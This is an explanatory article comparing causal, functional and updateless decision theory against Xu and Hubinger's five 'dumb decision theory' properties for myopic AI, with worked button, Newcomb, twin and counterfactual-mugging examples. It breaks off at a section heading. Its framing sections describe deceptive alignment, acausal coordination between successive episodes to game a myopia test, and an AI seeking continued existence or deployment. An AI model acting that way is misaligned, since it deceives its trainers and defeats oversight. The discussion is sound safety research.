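# CDT, UDT and FDT compared: defection against copies, two-boxing, precommitment and anthropic neutrality

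## Which properties are the theories tested on, and who wanted them?

A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and preferences and returns a choice. The beliefs come as probabilities and the preferences as utilities, numbers that run higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Most decision theories tell the agent to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add the products, and take the act with the largest total. That total is the act's expected utility. Suppose a trader is deciding whether to rent a stall at an outdoor market. She would gain 100 on a dry day and lose 40 on a wet one, and she puts the chance of rain at 30%. Renting is then worth

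0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−40) = 70 − 12 = 58,

and staying at home is worth 0, so she rents.

Rain does not depend on whether she rents, so the case is easy. Decision theorists disagree about cases where the uncertain event is correlated with the choice but not caused by it. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or the opaque box and a second box containing a small sum. A predictor with an excellent record has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes cannot empty the opaque one, yet agents who take both nearly always find it empty. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself is in much the same position, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice.

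An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including inside a copy or a predictor's model. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy that is best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows that policy whatever it later observes.

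Philosophers mostly ask which of these theories is rational. AI researchers have often had a related interest. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts decision theory under the heading of highly reliable agent designs. The AI safety researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, by contrast, wanted an agent that would turn down certain bargains even when accepting them would benefit it. Their *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) lists five properties such an agent should have, but they did not claim that an agent with those properties would be rational.

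### Agents that never wait for a reward

The post is about agents that care only about the present. *Myopia*, an index page for writing on the subject, dates it to 10 March 2021. Xu and Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero, by which they mean that it gives later rewards no weight.

They want such agents because they worry that training might produce a deceptively aligned system, one that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network step by step towards better scores. Xu and Hubinger suggest viewing deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later". An agent that never makes that sacrifice would seem to have no motive to deceive.

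Xu and Hubinger do not claim that myopia is enough to make an agent safe. A myopic agent that tries to imitate humans could see someone buying paperclips, conclude that humans acquire paperclips, and convert the universe into them. An agent could also have "do not press the button" as its immediate goal, and myopia would not stop it from acting on that goal. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to tell whether it is safe. They think the worrying case, an agent whose immediate goal is to do well at SGD, is unlikely in practice. Such a goal is more complicated than most training objectives, and they expect no path to it along which every small step improves training performance.

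Xu and Hubinger also separate myopic training from myopic cognition, and say that the first may fail to produce the second. The difference matters because developers can choose how to give rewards but cannot directly choose how the resulting system thinks. The five properties concern the resulting agent's reasoning. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), by contrast, is a recent method of myopic training that optimises each action against a human's sense of whether the action is generally good. Daniel Filan (2025) discussed it on his podcast with David Lindner of Google DeepMind.

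### The button

In Xu and Hubinger's test case, an agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives it +1 reward in the current episode (one self-contained run of a task) and −10 in the next, while refraining gives it 0 in both. They assume that the agent's utility equals the reward it receives. OpenAI has since described a related idea, "reward-seeking", in which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

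If the agent multiplies next-episode reward by a weight w, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10w. A fully far-sighted agent (w = 1) values pressing at −9 and refrains, while a time-limited myopic agent (w = 0) values it at +1 and presses. The agent refrains whenever w is above 0.1, so even a slight concern for the next episode stops it from pressing.

Xu and Hubinger want agents that robustly press the button, even though pressing does damage over time. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, which is the pattern they associate with deception. The button is a test for that pattern, and pressing it indicates that the pattern is absent.

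One commenter found it odd for an action in one episode to change the reward in another, since reinforcement learning normally treats episodes as independent. The reply was that the example breaks this independence on purpose, because doing so can reveal non-myopia that would otherwise stay hidden. Abram Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) helps explain why. Strategies that span episodes have no benefit in an episodic setting, so a learner has no need to acquire them. An agent may therefore look short-sighted there only because it had no opportunity to act otherwise.

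A myopic agent passes so far, but a problem arises when it considers the agents before it. The agent at time T might accept a deal to refrain if and only if the agent at T−1 refrained. The table gives the reward the agent at T receives within its own episode, which is all it cares about.

| | Agent at T−1 pressed | Agent at T−1 refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at T presses | 1 − 10 = −9 | +1 |
| Agent at T refrains | −10 | 0 |

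Each agent after the first gets −9 if everyone presses and 0 if everyone refrains. The difference is the +9 that Xu and Hubinger attribute to the deal, and the agent receives it in the present, without giving the future any weight.

No negotiation has to take place. The agents in successive episodes reason alike and know that they do. Each can therefore take its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor chose: "if I press, then it pressed, and I am at −9". This is superrationality, cooperation on the ground that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. The resemblance need not be perfect either. If the predecessor's act matches the agent's own with probability p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p by this way of reckoning and refraining is worth −10(1 − p), so refraining comes out ahead once p exceeds 0.55. (The post ends this passage with agents who might accept the reasoning and "press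 the button", which must be a slip for refraining. An author acknowledged in the comments that he had reversed the set-up while editing and missed a sentence.)

Within either column of the table, however, pressing is better by exactly 1. The predecessor has already acted, so the agent can't change which column it is in. An agent that compares the two rows within a column therefore presses every time. Whether an agent compares within a column or along the diagonal depends on its decision theory, not on how much it cares about the future, so Xu and Hubinger needed a decision-theoretic kind of myopia in addition to the time-limited kind.

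They admit that the analogy with real training is loose in one respect, because it is unclear what would serve as the reward. They see continued existence as the obvious candidate, since a system that fails to deceive might undergo a large SGD update. Another candidate is deployment, which has a small probability but a vast expected benefit.

### The five properties

Most of these problems, Xu and Hubinger write, seem to come from the agent's being "too smart". They gave the name "dumb decision theory" (DDT) to a hypothetical theory that would make an agent proof against them. Xu's own copy of the post numbers the properties they wanted:

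1. DDT agents always defect against copies of themselves in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In Newcomb-type problems they always take both boxes.
2. They always try to cheat on acausal trade deals, which are cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other but can predict each other. They pose as agents who accept, and then try to back out. In particular, they are unable to precommit, that is, to fix a later choice in advance so that they carry it out even when breaking it would then pay.
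3. They never reason about anthropic uncertainty, uncertainty about which of several possible observers, copies or moments one is. They always think they know who they are.
4. They never accept counterfactual muggings. In a counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent to pay after losing a coin toss, and would have rewarded it after a win only if it was the sort of agent that pays. In a poker version, where showing a low card helps at that moment but gives away one's high cards on other deals, DDT agents always show the low card.
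5. They never modify themselves into agents of another kind, and they never create agents of another kind.

The second property is the inability to precommit. Writers on decision theory usually count this against a theory, because agents that cannot bind themselves lose out on bargains that depend on a promise. Here the designers want it, because an agent that can bind itself can join the button deal, and if every agent in a chain keeps the deal, they all refrain.

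Under the same property, the agent cheats, which involves pretending to accept a deal. This is odd for an agent meant to have no motive for deception, and the purpose does not obviously require it, since an agent that openly refused every deal would press the button just as reliably. Xu and Hubinger point to a proposal for making AI systems reject all such deals as one way to achieve the property, so they probably care more about whether the agent refuses to be bound than whether it pretends to accept.

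The fifth property requires the first four to last and, unlike them, concerns no particular dilemma. Without it, an agent could have all four and then rewrite itself so that it no longer had them.

### The verdict on CDT

Xu and Hubinger said that CDT has properties 1, 2 and 4 and might have property 3. They said it lacks property 5 because CDT agents get lower utility than UDT or FDT agents on many decision problems, and so will modify themselves to accept acausal trades and counterfactual muggings. They said that UDT and FDT agents will accept both, which rules out properties 2 and 4, but they did not separately assess those theories on properties 1, 3 and 5.

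The post contains no derivation of these claims. The table above supports part of the case, since an agent that counts only the causal effects of its act compares outcomes within a column and presses. But the verdicts on properties 2 and 5 seem hard to reconcile. Rewriting oneself to keep a bargain looks very much like a precommitment, and if a CDT agent will do that, it is not clear in what sense it is unable to precommit. The answer has to depend on what the agent can do to itself and when.

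Hubinger's work soon moved away from this test for myopia. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an August 2021 follow-up that proposed a specific theory, stopped using classic puzzles such as Newcomb's problem as the benchmark, on the ground that they left the trade-off between capability and deception unclear. That is a reason to doubt that the list picks out the agents a designer should want, but it doesn't affect whether CDT has the listed properties. Readers have kept returning to the list. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, linked to the post from an essay on whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives.

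### Dumb, or only different?

One commenter on the post reacted to the word "dumb". The commenter was amused by the idea and allowed that it might be the best shot available, but got "a sense of doom" from imagining that the fate of the world depends on keeping AIs dumb in some ways while they outgrow people in others. The commenter compared this to a crocodile wrestler holding the animal's jaws shut, which works because the muscles that open them are much weaker than the ones that close them.

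The reply was that one could also see DDT as a different sort of agent, dumb by human standards but not intrinsically. Such an agent could think that others engaged in acausal trade were sacrificing utility for no reason. The reply conceded "some slight awkwardness", since UDT agents will get more utility than DDT agents on the decision problems that agents in this universe actually meet.

Both halves of that reply are right about the button. Each agent that presses would have scored 1 lower by refraining, given what its predecessor had already done. Yet a long line of agents that press averages close to −9 each, while a line of agents that refrain gets 0. The pressers look dumb if a theory is judged by how its followers fare, but not if it is judged by what each act causes. The concession goes beyond the button, though, and needs evidence that the exchange lacks, since nobody named the real-world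 problems on which UDT agents would do better.

The commenter then made a more practical objection, that ensuring an AI is a DDT agent would probably be about as hard as aligning it in the first place. Under property 3, for example, an agent that always thinks it knows who it is might be quite certain that it is in a simulation, and would then act accordingly. The designers need the agent to hold a much narrower belief, roughly that humans made it and that no other intelligence had a hand in arranging those humans. The commenter doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. This seems correct as a criticism of the wording, because an agent's certainty about who it is doesn't help the designers if it is certain of the wrong thing.

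## How do CDT, FDT and UDT each work out a choice?

CDT, FDT and UDT agents all maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is worth

P(pass if she studies) × u(study and pass) + P(fail if she studies) × u(study and fail),

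and the theories differ in how they read the word "if".

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as "given that", so it asks how likely it is to pass a test given that it studies. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility, treating each act as evidence about the outcome whether or not the act helps cause it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical example of such a student. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, because not studying is more fun. Failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she studies.

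### CDT: intervening on the act

A causal theorist agrees that the student should study, because studying would help her pass. But the theorist can't reach that conclusion using probabilities of passing and failing that stay the same whether or not she studies. Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails, so with those fixed probabilities it would always come out ahead.

The philosopher David Lewis avoided this in 1981 by dividing up the possibilities differently. Each possibility is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how outcomes depend causally on the acts open to the agent. The utility of an act A is then

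U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, P(K) is the agent's credence in K, and V(A and K) is the value of doing A when K is true. The credences are unconditional. The agent uses the same P(K) for every act, because nothing it does can alter which dependency hypothesis is true.

With suitable credences, the student's problem looks like this:

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
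|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Studying is worth 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and not studying is worth 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. EDT gave the same figures, because the correlation between studying and passing comes entirely from the effect of studying.

The two theories lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. A standard example is the smoking lesion, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses to compare the theories. In the example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent gains 1,000 by smoking and 1,000,000 by not getting cancer.

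Suppose, to add some figures, that half of all people smoke, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. That makes 20% overall. An EDT agent with no other information about itself reckons its chance of avoiding cancer at 69.6% given that it smokes and 89.2% given that it refrains. Smoking is then worth 697,000 and refraining 892,000, so it refrains. A CDT agent uses 20% as the probability of the lesion for both acts, which puts its chance of avoiding cancer at 79.4% either way. It values smoking at 795,000 and refraining at 794,000, and it smokes. (Some refined versions of EDT also favour smoking, as Yudkowsky and Soares note.)

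CDT also has a graphical version, which makes it easier to compare with FDT. It uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x].

P is the agent's probability distribution, G its causal graph, x what it has observed, and V the utility of the outcome. "Argmax over a" means the act a that makes the quantity after it largest. The agent conditions on x, updating its probabilities on what it has seen, and then evaluates each act in turn. The operation do(ACT = a) sets the act to a, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. In the lesion case, this cuts the arrow from lesion to smoking, so setting the act to "smoke" doesn't change the probability that the agent has the lesion. In Xu and Hubinger's button game, the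 previous agent's act isn't downstream of the agent's own, so a CDT agent holds it fixed and presses.

### FDT: intervening on the function

An FDT agent does the same kind of surgery on a different node, the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)].

The quotation marks show that the agent intervenes on the variable in its own model that stands for whatever FDT returns on these inputs. The definition refers to itself, but this is harmless because an agent can name a value before working it out, just as anyone can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum.

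For this to work, the graph has to show everything that would change if the function returned something else, which takes more than causal links. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In their example, a calculator in Paris shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and a working calculator on the other side of the world will show 7336 for the same sum, although neither affects the other. What a scribe copies down from the Paris calculator depends on it causally, which they treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

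To evaluate each option, an FDT agent supposes that its decision function returns that option, changes everything that subjunctively depends on the function, and keeps the rest as it was. It smokes in the lesion case, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision. A copy of the agent and a predictor with a good model of it both do, so the FDT agent supposes that their outputs change along with its own, and it therefore refrains in the button game.

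*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), the peer-reviewed statement of FDT, has the same core. The differences between the theories don't matter in everyday cases. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever everything correlated with the act, apart from the decision function itself, is correlated because the act causes it.

### UDT: choosing by the prior

Wei Dai proposed UDT on the LessWrong forum in 2009, while waiting for Yudkowsky to publish the details of an earlier theory, timeless decision theory. The forum's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the problem he was addressing as dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it later makes. A UDT agent should behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have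 wanted to make, without having to think of each one beforehand.

One way to picture the theory is to treat the world as a program that calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine whenever the agent has a decision to make. The agent is unsure which program it is in, and has a prior over the candidates. When an observation arrives, the agent doesn't cross off the programs that conflict with it. The observation is only the input to the current call, and the agent asks which output on that input would make things go best across all the programs, weighted by the prior. As a formula, the first version (UDT 1.0) responds to an observation x with

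argmax over a of E[V | my algorithm returns a on input x],

where the expectation comes from the prior. Wei Dai then found a fault in this and replaced it with UDT 1.1, which first works out the best policy,

π* = argmax over π of E[V | my algorithm carries out policy π],

and then does whatever π* assigns to x.

The fault appears when copies of an agent need to act differently from each other. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each picks A or B without communicating, and both receive 10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

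Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 asks what its algorithm should return on input "1". The answer depends on what the algorithm returns on input "2", and since nothing favours A over B, copy 1 may well put that at 50–50. Each option then has an expected value of 5. If copy 1 breaks ties alphabetically, it picks A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing. If copy 1 predicts this and switches to B, copy 2 will switch too.

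UDT 1.1 compares four policies. "Always A" and "always B" are worth 0, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are worth 10 each. The best two tie, but both copies are choosing between the same two policies, so they settle on the same one and each carries out its own part.

UDT 1.0 agents don't always fail here. A copy that already expected its algorithm to return B on input "2" would pick A on input "1", and the pair would succeed if copy 2 had the matching belief. But the procedure doesn't supply those beliefs. LessWrong gives an example in which they matter even though the copies want the same thing. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other result chooses differently. Suppose the agent believes with probability r that it would take $10 after the other result, whatever it chooses now. Taking $10 is worth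 10r and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so a UDT 1.0 agent takes the $10 if r is above two-thirds. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and always takes the $20.

### Using evidence without updating on it

It may sound as though a UDT agent ignores what it learns. It doesn't, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Suppose the trader from the market, who gains 100 on a dry day and loses 40 on a wet one, now sees a forecast that is right 90% of the time in either kind of weather. The chance of rain is still 30%. The joint probabilities are 0.27 for a wet forecast and rain, 0.07 for a wet forecast and a dry day, 0.63 for a dry forecast and a dry day, and 0.03 for a dry forecast and rain. By the prior, her four policies are worth:

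| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always rent the stall | 58 |
| Rent only if the forecast is dry | 61.8 |
| Rent only if the forecast is wet | −3.8 |
| Never rent | 0 |

A UDT trader picks the second policy and stays at home when the forecast is wet. A CDT trader who sees a wet forecast updates on it, values renting at −3.8 ÷ 0.34, or about −11, and also stays at home. Updating only divides the figures for that forecast by its probability, which can't change how the options rank.

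The two procedures can disagree only when what the agent would do after one observation changes what it gets after another. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the reward for winning the toss depends on whether the agent would pay after losing it.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that judging choices by the prior goes wrong even in ordinary cases. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. Avocado does best by his prior, yet he should obviously take the hummus. Abram Demski replied in the comments that the prior should be used to compare policies. Suppose the prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being the favourite, and the favourite is worth 1 and the other sandwich 0. Then "always avocado" scores 0.7 and "take whichever I turn out to prefer" scores 1. This reply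 seems to settle the sandwich case, but not cases where the branches interact.

### Two changes from CDT, and where FDT stands

A CDT agent treats itself as controlling a physical act and its effects, and it updates on its observations before comparing its options. UDT therefore differs on both points, and an agent could adopt either change without the other.

Counterfactual mugging shows that the changes are separate. According to LessWrong, an EDT agent that the predictor asks to commit itself before it learns how the coin fell will agree to pay, because it regards its choice as correlated with the predictor's simulation. After the toss it refuses, having updated. A CDT agent refuses even before it learns the result, provided that the predictor has already scanned it, since nothing it does now can affect the scan. It has no bad news to update on at that point, so updating can't be what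 makes it refuse. (Both results assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility of being the simulation itself.)

| Theory | What the agent treats its choice as settling | Does it condition on its observations first? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its physical act and the effects of that act | Yes |
| EDT | Its act and whatever the act is evidence for | Yes |
| FDT, 2017 formula | The output of its function on the present input, wherever something computes it | No |
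| UDT 1.0 | The output of its algorithm on the present input, and whatever that is evidence for | No |
| UDT 1.1 | Its outputs on all inputs together, and whatever they are evidence for | No |

FDT's formula ranges over acts, as CDT's does, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the observation x enters it in a different place. When its observations change from x to y, a CDT agent conditions its model on y instead of x. An FDT agent intervenes on a different node, the one for its output on input y, and never conditions on y. The 2017 formula therefore already avoids updating on observations, as UDT 1.0 does. Presumably it also shares UDT 1.0's trouble with numbered copies, which see different inputs and so intervene on different nodes.

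Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that in their "preferred formalization" FDT agents evaluate policies rather than acts, which matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas but not in the ones they discuss. In that form, FDT corresponds to UDT 1.1.

The remaining difference between FDT and UDT is how the agent works out what goes along with its output. An FDT agent intervenes on a graph, as a CDT agent does, while a UDT agent conditions, as an EDT agent does. In a quote on LessWrong, Soares says that Wei Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of graphs. As Soares recalls, Dai is waiting for a method that conditions on a probability distribution representing uncertainty about logical facts. Nobody has a full theory of such distributions, so UDT's formula also contains a term that nobody can yet compute in general.

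### When do two things compute the same function?

The main objection to FDT is that its definition relies on facts about which function a physical process computes, and those facts may not exist. MacAskill asks us to imagine a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator does the sum and then reverses the sign of the answer, which is a different function from ours. If the sign means "positive" there, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which it is. There would then also be no deeper fact about whether a predictor's simulation computes the same function as the agent, and what an FDT agent should do would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to read the simulation's output.

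He adds that most accounts of computation make this worse, because they allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to share the structure of the FDT algorithm, an FDT agent would have to suppose that the economy changed with its decision.

One answer to the calculator case is that an agent doesn't need the label "same function". Anyone who knows how the two machines are built can prove what one will show from what the other shows, whatever the minus sign means, and an agent can use that proof in deciding. This seems right, and it covers exact copies well, since any consistent way of reading one of two physically identical machines applies equally to the other. But it doesn't help with a rough predictor, because the agent can prove very little about it.

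MacAskill also presses that point, with the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats her success as mere correlation and takes both boxes. We can imagine a long series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, leading from her to a perfect simulator. Somewhere in that series, a tiny physical change in the predictor would reverse the FDT agent's choice, which MacAskill finds very implausible. An FDT agent could make the change less abrupt by assigning a probability to whether the prediction depends on its algorithm, but there would still have to be a fact about whether it does.

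### What if the function had returned something else?

FDT has a further problem even if everyone agrees on which systems compute the function. A mathematical function could not have given a different output for the same input. So to evaluate any option it won't take, an FDT agent has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible.

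The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published parts of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his main objections is that FDT has agents suppose something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do this to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If FDT agents reasoned that way, they could conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million. An agent that suspended this rule would be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, so its credences would violate the laws of probability. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that assumes credences obey those laws.

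Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes a different FDT output in problem P may keep FDT's actual output in an unrelated problem Q fixed. If the output in Q changes too, an FDT agent could choose an act in P for the sake of what it would gain in Q. MacAskill concludes that without an account of these suppositions, FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note".

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They call the lack of such an account FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, and say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in the field. Both theories' formulas take a graph as given. Pearl has explained how to infer the causal graph CDT needs from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer the graph FDT needs.

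They do insist that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions, mostly about how a prediction would change if its own output were different, and people already manage this fairly well. Mathematicians can reason this way because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, and a deliberating agent similarly doesn't know what its function will return. The comparison would fail for an agent able to prove its own choice in advance.

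They also argue that CDT makes an impossible supposition of its own, because a CDT agent imagines its act changing while the output of its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, your decision function also returns "one box" in the imagined scenario. Schwarz seems to have the stronger argument, at least for Lewis's version of CDT, since Lewis's sum doesn't require the agent to hold the function's output fixed.

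Demski defended the approach differently in his comments on MacAskill's critique. As he understands it, FDT was an umbrella term for a family of theories, and some of the vagueness was deliberate. He thinks UDT states the main idea more concretely, since "best policy by the prior" has a definite meaning in any game with one player and a known tree of chance events and choices. He concedes that this leaves out uncertainty about logic and games with several players. He also argues that EDT has similar problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions.

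The objection is therefore strongest when the agent faces a rough predictor or another agent that is only similar to it. A CDT agent's reasoning about a copy involves no impossible supposition, and UDT's advice is definite in a fully specified one-player game. It is also hard to see how an agent's output could change without the same change in an exact copy given the same input, whatever the full theory of impossible suppositions turns out to be.

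### Definitions without impossible suppositions

Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't chosen an easier supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Agents who choose A and agents who don't could both exist, so the agent wouldn't have to suppose anything impossible. This would work well if a predictor had examined the agent, because she would have found a different kind of agent and predicted accordingly. It would not obviously work for a copy with a separate history, since supposing that I am a different kind of agent doesn't imply that my copy is different too.

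A recent attempt to tidy up the definitions of EDT and CDT also relies on possible suppositions only. The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective and then write them as if they were facts about the world. He models a decision problem as a set of equations, each of which fixes one variable from its causes and a random term. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms. To these he adds a variable D for the decision theory the agent follows and a variable M for the agent's own model of its situation. For an agent whose model is m, the definitions are

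EDT: A = argmax over a of E(U | A = a; m)

CDT: A = argmax over a of E(U(a); m)

where A is the act, U is utility, and U(a) is the utility that would result if some outside intervention set the act to a. The m marks each expectation as part of the agent's model, which may be wrong.

This lets Sjölander define one theory as doing better than another when a population's average utility would be higher if everyone in it followed the first theory than if everyone followed the second. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. If the agents' models are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better exactly when Δ is less than x/z. With the usual sums of 1,000 and 1,000,000, EDT does better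 if the switch raises that probability by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Sjölander does not define FDT or UDT, but he likens his variable D to the one that Levinstein and Soares use for the agent's decision algorithm. The resemblance is limited because D could really have been different, and in his example a policy-maker changes it, perhaps through education. In FDT, the agent itself imagines changing a function's output, even though that output could not have been different.

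Sjölander's CDT may also not be the one Lewis defended. The expectations in Sjölander's definitions are averages over the agent's population, while Lewis's credences concern the agent's own case. Sjölander calls the individual version "personal decision theory" and suspects that some authors have always meant this by "CDT".

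## Do they defect against a copy and take both boxes?

Xu and Hubinger said that CDT defects against copies and takes both boxes, the first property on their list, but did not say separately whether FDT or UDT does.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the first choice as a dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, can't communicate, and know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's winnings in dollars, which stand for utility, and the twin's winnings mirror them.

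| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A CDT agent starts with some credence c that the twin will cooperate. Nothing it does can affect the twin, so it uses the same c for both acts. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000c, and defecting is worth

1,001,000c + 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c + 1,000.

Defecting is better by 1,000 whatever c is, so the agent defects, even if it is certain that the twin will make the same choice. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets 1,000.

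An FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision function returned "cooperate" or "defect". The twin computes the same function, so each of them would get 1,000,000 if it returned "cooperate" and 1,000 if it returned "defect", and the FDT agent therefore cooperates. A UDT agent also cooperates, because a copy of its algorithm is sure to return the same output on the same input. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. None of these agents cares what the twin gets, and those that cooperate do so because they expect to get more money themselves.

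### Newcomb's problem with the same stakes

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box "one-boxing" and taking both "two-boxing". If a CDT agent has credence c that the opaque box is full, it values one-boxing at $1,000,000c and two-boxing at $1,000,000c + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every credence, so the agent two-boxes. The sums are the same as in the copy dilemma.

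For an EDT agent, the probability that the box is full varies with the agent's choice. If the predictor is right with probability R about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the conditional expected payoff is 1,000,000R for one-boxing and 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000 for two-boxing.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 50.05% | 500,500 | 500,500 |
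| 60% | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 |

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy is above ½(1 + s/L), where s is the small sum and L is the large sum. If the large sum is a thousand times the small one, that threshold is 50.05%. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in print in 1969, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), however, the statistician Radford Neal says he thinks many people would still take only one.

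An FDT agent uses the same probabilities as an EDT agent if the predictor works by modelling the agent's decision function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the FDT agent one-boxes and 99% likely to be empty if it two-boxes. The agent therefore one-boxes. A UDT agent conditions on its own output and also one-boxes.

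David Lewis argued in 1979 that the copy dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In both, the agent can take or leave a thousand, and may also get a million, depending on something it cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, it gets the million if the predictor expected it to leave the thousand. In the copy dilemma, it gets the million if its twin leaves her thousand. The twin therefore serves as a prediction of the agent, whether or not anyone intended her to. Lewis thought the ideal way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to simulate him by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament, and seeing what it does.

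Cooperating can have the higher conditional expectation even if the replica is a poor one. As Neal explains, Lewis measured reliability by averaging two probabilities: that the twin cooperates given that the agent does, and that she defects given that the agent does. The average only has to be above 50.05%. EDT can give odd advice when the two probabilities are far apart. Suppose a predictor is correct for 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, an average of 55%. One-boxing is then worth 200,000 and two-boxing 101,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes while believing that it will probably get nothing. Neal wonders whether people who say they accept EDT would do this.

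### A rock marked "cooperate"

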